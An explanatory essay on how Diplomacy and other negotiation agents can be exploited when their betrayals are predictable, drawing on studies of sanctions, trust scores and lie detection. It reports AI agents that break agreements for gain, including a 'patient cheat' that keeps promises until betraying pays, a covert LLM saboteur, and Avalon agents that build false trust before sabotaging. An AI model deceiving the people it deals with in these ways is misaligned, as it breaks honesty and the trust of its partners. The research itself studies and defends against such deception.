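The winner of the MIT competition did not reveal its plans and still left its opponents satisfied, but each of its negotiations was a single encounter. A Diplomacy ally faces the same neighbours every turn, and they can learn when it is likely to betray them. A designer has four main ways to stop them from exploiting this. The agent could make its switching trigger partly random, hide who it is or how it plays, change alliances more slowly, or remember and punish betrayals.

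### A partly random trigger

Randomness is most useful against bait. Suppose an agent attacks whenever its ally leaves three centres open, and the ally does so on purpose, with units close enough to return. If the agent attacks, the ally gains 3 points. If it doesn't, the ally has wasted a turn and loses 1. When the agent attacks with probability q, the bait earns the ally an average of

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

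Baiting the agent is therefore worthwhile only if it attacks more than a quarter of the time. If it attacks exactly a quarter of the time, even someone who knows the whole rule gains nothing by baiting it. But the agent then also misses three out of four real openings, losing an average of 3 points per opening if each is worth 4.

Anthony and colleagues note that an exact best response would be deterministic and highly exploitable. They trained their agents with an approximate version that responds to a random sample of what the other players might do. Their exploiters gained less against this version than against the networks it was meant to improve, although a better exploiter might have gained more.

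A designer should limit the randomness to attacks, because an agent with random support orders would be of little use as an ally.

### Hiding the agent

Meta hid which player was the bot in its tournament, so people who had studied Diplodocus had trouble using what they knew. Anonymity doesn't limit the agent's tactics, but it also hides any good record the agent has. A neighbour who can't identify an agent that has kept its alliances for fifty games has no more reason to leave a border open to it than to any other stranger.

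Hiding an agent's identity also works less well as the agent becomes more common. Gray and colleagues point out that people may copy the style of a very strong bot, which others may then learn to exploit. An opponent doesn't need to know which player is the bot if half the players behave like it. The same problem would arise if many people used copies of one negotiating agent.

### Changing sides more slowly

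Expert 1 complained that Diplodocus-Low sometimes undid its good work with an ally before collecting the gains. A designer could make the agent stay with its ally unless switching is worth at least 2 points more. The agent would then pass up the one-point gains for which Diplodocus almost always switches, and its ally could leave small openings unguarded.

However, an ally who knew about this margin could exploit it by keeping more than its share of what the two conquer, until the agent was almost 2 points worse off than if it had switched. The Austrian bot that stayed loyal to Italy on webDiplomacy shows where this can lead. A delay has a similar drawback, since an agent that waits two turns before it reacts lets a treacherous ally attack twice without a response.

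The agent can avoid much of this disadvantage if it passes up small gains from attacking an ally but responds at once when the ally attacks. To keep responding for more than a turn, it would have to remember the betrayal, which Diplodocus can't do.

### Agreements between programs

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built Diplomacy agents that remember broken agreements. They took programs that played without messages and added one of two protocols for making agreements about the next turn. Under the peace protocol, two players could agree not to enter each other's provinces or supply centres or help anyone else do so. Under the other protocol, players proposed exact orders for both sides. Each player could choose only one proposal, and two players had a deal only if they chose the same one.

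Before offering peace, a program simulated the next turn with and without the agreement and made the offer if it expected to do better with it. To rank proposals for exact orders, it multiplied the two sides' gains:

(my value with the deal − my value without it) × (your value with the deal − your value without it)

The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. A deal that gives each side a gain of 3 points scores 9, while one that gives one side 5 and the other 1 scores 5, so the rule favours balanced deals. Each side's gain is measured against what it could expect without the deal, which includes the chance of making a better deal with somebody else.

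When agreements were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. With peace agreements alone, they won up to 56% more often.

Kramár and colleagues then added programs that could break agreements. One type ignored its agreements when choosing orders. A second type calculated its best orders on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement, and broke the agreement whenever that was to its advantage. The second type won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements.

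This is good evidence that a Diplomacy player can benefit from an agent's predictability. The cheat knows from the agreement what its partner will do, and the partner will trust it again next turn whatever happens. Cheats that used this knowledge had a bigger advantage than those that ignored it. But even the cheats that ignored it won more often than the honest programs, so part of the advantage came from being free to act while the partner was bound by the agreement.

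### Punishing a broken agreement

The researchers tried two defences, both lasting for the rest of the game. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make that player lose. They chose the orders with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × the cheat's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the cheat 15%, while another gives them 18% and 10%. An agent that cares only about winning picks the first. A sanctioning agent picks the second, giving up 2 points to cost the cheat 5.

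Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the cheats' advantage but didn't always remove it. Sanctions worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the cheats, they won much more often than the cheats did.

These cheats broke agreements for even a slight gain, so they made enemies early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a more patient cheat and tuned it against six sanctioning agents. It kept all its agreements until breaking one would gain it enough and its partners could do little in return. They tried many settings for these two conditions, playing over 40,000 games with each. The table shows how the best settings did.

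| | Peace agreements | Exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the patient cheat kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The last row compares win rates. Punishment removed nearly all the benefit of cheating. If every game had a winner, a 1.7% advantage would mean that the patient cheat won about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.3%.

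In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the result on DeepMind's website, two of the researchers, Bachrach and Kramár (2022), write that sanctioning broken promises helps to keep agents honest. The patient cheat had an honest record, but it kept its word only until breaking it was to its advantage. A partner who looked only at the record would trust it most just before the betrayal, whereas one who knew its two conditions for betrayal could start guarding the border in time.

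Sanctions also hurt the agents that impose them. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only nearly stable, because agents may do better if they stop sanctioning or start cheating. This problem gets worse when many players cheat.

An agent would also find it harder to punish the right player in an ordinary no-press game. When players agree on exact orders, it is clear who broke the agreement, but without agreements an ally's wrong guess can look like a betrayal. If a loyal ally looks like a traitor on 5% of turns, an agent that never forgives has a 64% chance of turning on it within 20 turns.

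### How reliable must punishment be?

An agent can deter stabs without punishing every one. In the earlier example, a stab gains 4 points and then costs the stabber 3 points for each turn that the victim fights back. Suppose the victim fights back with probability p, and does so for n turns. The stab earns 4 − 3np on average, so it loses points if

p > 4 ÷ (3n)

| Turns of retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed to deter a stab |
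|---|---|
| 1 | impossible, since even certain retaliation costs only 3 |
| 2 | more than 67% |
| 4 | more than 33% |
| 10 | more than 13% |

With four turns left, an agent that retaliates slightly more than one time in three makes stabbing unprofitable, so it can leave some doubtful cases unpunished. If the game has a 40% chance of ending before each new turn, the expected number of turns left is only 1.5, and the agent has to retaliate 89% of the time.

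The formula also suggests that punishments can be short. An agent that retaliates against nine in ten stabs needs to fight back for only two turns, which makes the stabber lose an average of 5.4 points. If the agent then forgives, a mistake leads to a two-turn fight instead of a war for the rest of the game.

These figures assume that the victim is still strong enough to make the stabber lose 3 points a turn. The patient cheat typically struck with about 19 turns left, when a 7% chance of such retaliation would have deterred it. It struck anyway because it had waited until its partners were too weak to do much harm. An agent that wants its threats to work must keep enough force near its ally, which gives up some of the alliance's benefit.

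The ally also has to know that the agent will retaliate. The patient cheat learned to keep its word because the researchers tuned it over a huge number of games against sanctioning agents. A person meeting a sanctioning agent for the first time might betray it and start a fight that hurts both. The builder of a retaliating agent should therefore tell its partners how it retaliates, which conflicts with hiding its identity or policy.

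Kramár and colleagues added sanctions to trained networks without retraining them, so a similar change might work for Diplodocus. Diplodocus would need a short record of which players had attacked it after a period of cooperation, and its search would have to count those players' expected scores against its own for a few turns.

### Knowing whom to distrust

An agent that kept a record of its partners from one game to the next could avoid the bad ones from the start. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use such a record. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each deal had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, and passed if at least four agents accepted it within 15 rounds. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had to make its objections sound reasonable.

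After each project, the agents gave each other trust scores between 0 and 1, which were all they carried into the next one. Some agents judged freely, and others followed a rubric. The rest counted good and bad behaviour, and a formula turned the counts into a score:

trust = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

Three good marks and one bad one give a score of 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Older marks count for less.

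The study focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth project, honest agents in the main version gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method, compared with 25% for random guessing. Yet having these scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals.

The researchers then gave Grok agents the same scores, this time with instructions on how to use them when making proposals and voting. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in a second version of the game, with only one hard bargainer among the four honest agents. Without scores, Grok agents reached a deal 45.5% of the time.

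| | Formula | Rubric | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scores only | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores with instructions | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

Sarker and colleagues call this shortfall the trust–agreement gap. They define it as the highest rate of agreement with its trust scores that a model could reach under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody knows the best instructions, so the differences in the table (16.5 to 30.5 points) are estimates of the gap's minimum size. In the main version, which had two hard bargainers, the differences were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

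Some of the improvement may come from the instructions. When Grok agents received the instructions with random scores, they reached a deal 55.5% of the time, ten percentage points more than with no scores, though that difference could be chance. The scores probably matter as well, since agents that judged freely and had instructions throughout reached a deal 68.5% of the time, significantly more than with random scores. Gemini gained much less from instructions, although it was better than Grok at telling the saboteur from the others.

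The agents' private reasoning suggests what went wrong. Negotiations often failed because an honest agent and the saboteur both rejected a deal that every honest agent could have accepted. This happened in about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust scores in the main version. The honest agent usually knew who the saboteur was, but it realised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

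A Diplomacy player who foresees a stab also has to work out which orders would take advantage of it. That extra step may protect a predictable agent from some opponents, but only weakly, because a few lines of instructions were enough to help Grok. The record in the study was also unusually informative, since the saboteur wanted the same thing in every game. An ally who is loyal until something triggers a switch is harder to judge.

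### When the record misleads

In the board game Avalon, a player's aims can change from game to game because each game assigns new roles at random. A hidden minority of "evil" players tries to sabotage missions, while the others try to send only people they can trust. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games between copies of GPT-5.1, with roles revealed at the end of each game. In most of them, the agents kept notes about each other from earlier games.

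In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. Ellawela counted how often the agents' notes described each player in favourable terms, such as "trustworthy". In the remaining games, the two players with the best reputations after game 20 got 46% more places on missions than the two with the worst.

The agents seem to have relied on reputation too much, since all five were the same model under different names and a player's past roles don't affect its next one. Some agents noticed this problem. In game 35, one warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil. The comparison also doesn't account for the roles players drew in the later games, and those who happened to be good more often might have got more places anyway.

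Evil players also built trust within a game by letting early missions succeed. They did this in 9 of 12 five-player games when the model used medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. Twelve games are too few for a firm conclusion, but the patient cheat in Diplomacy used the same approach.

A record of a partner's agreements is therefore more useful if it includes how much the partner could have gained by breaking each one. One agreement that the partner kept when it could have taken two supply centres is better evidence of dependability than a hundred that were not worth breaking.

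### Checking the offer

An agent can also estimate the proposer's temptation to cheat before it accepts a proposal, even from a stranger. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a lie detector for full-press Diplomacy. The detector calculates three numbers, called bait, switch and edge, from Cicero's value estimates.

Suppose France offers to support England's attack on Munich but might move into Belgium instead. With the values invented earlier for the Belgian border, the numbers are:

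| | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | what England gains by attacking Munich if France keeps its word | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Switch | how much worse off England is if it attacks Munich and France breaks its word | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
| Edge | how much more France gains from breaking its word if England attacks Munich than if England turns back | 3 − (−1) = 4 |

All three numbers are positive, so the offer is attractive, dangerous to accept and useful to a liar. But the numbers would be the same if France were sincere, because they describe the position and not France's intentions. The detector therefore also uses the wording of the message. It learned from messages that players had marked as true or false when sending them.

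In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the detector flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. The other was a German proposal to Russia that Germany kept, although it could have profited from breaking it. For comparison, a small Llama 3.1 model flagged 45.5% of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

A flag from the detector is a good reason to guard a border, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a message is honest, since about 6% of unflagged messages were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. Two thirds of the lies the detector missed proposed no specific moves, so it could not calculate a bait, switch or edge. On a larger collection of games, which included Cicero, reviewers compared promises with orders and confirmed 73% of the detector's flags.

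### How to test the expert's claim

To test whether Diplodocus-Low can be exploited because it switches sides predictably, researchers would first have to show that someone can predict the switches. They could define a switch as an attack on a player the agent had supported in either of the previous two turns. They would then fit a forecasting model to some of the agent's games, using only what other players can see, such as the position, the recent orders and the year.

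The model would give the probability of a switch before each turn in games it had not seen. A good measure of these forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a switch as 1 and no switch as 0. If the agent switches on 10% of turns, always forecasting 10% gives an average of 0.09, so a useful model would have to score lower. Accuracy would be a poor measure because always predicting loyalty would be right 90% of the time. The researchers could also run the agent many times on the same position to find out how often it switches there, since that rate limits how good any forecast can be.

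People would then play several games as the agent's neighbour, knowing which country the agent was playing. Before each turn, one group would receive the model's forecast and the other only the average rate of switching. Both would be presented in the same way, because instructions about trust may change how people play even when the scores are uninformative.

The researchers should use one copy of the agent per game and fill the other five places with the same mix of bots for both groups. The two experts in Gray and colleagues' study each faced six copies of a bot, so it is hard to tell whether they gained as allies or as better players. Anthony and colleagues warn that a weak agent can appear hard to exploit if all its copies unite against whoever plays differently.

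A trained program could look for weaknesses over many more games. With the other six policies fixed, finding the best reply is an ordinary single-player learning problem. If Diplodocus-Low is too slow for this, the researchers could train the program against a fast imitation, as Gray and colleagues did for SearchBot, and then test it against the real agent. For comparison, they could give a second program the same amount of training against Diplodocus-High, so that it learns a different agent's habits, and then have it play Diplodocus-Low too.

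The researchers would need to record the agent's score as well as its neighbour's. If the forecast raises the neighbour's score and lowers the agent's, Expert 1 was right. If both scores rise at the expense of the other five players, the forecast has only made the two better allies.

The test would need many games, because a player's score varies by about 28 points from one game to the next. The researchers would need about 125 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, and about 490 for a 5-point gain. Trained programs would therefore probably have to do most of the searching for small weaknesses.
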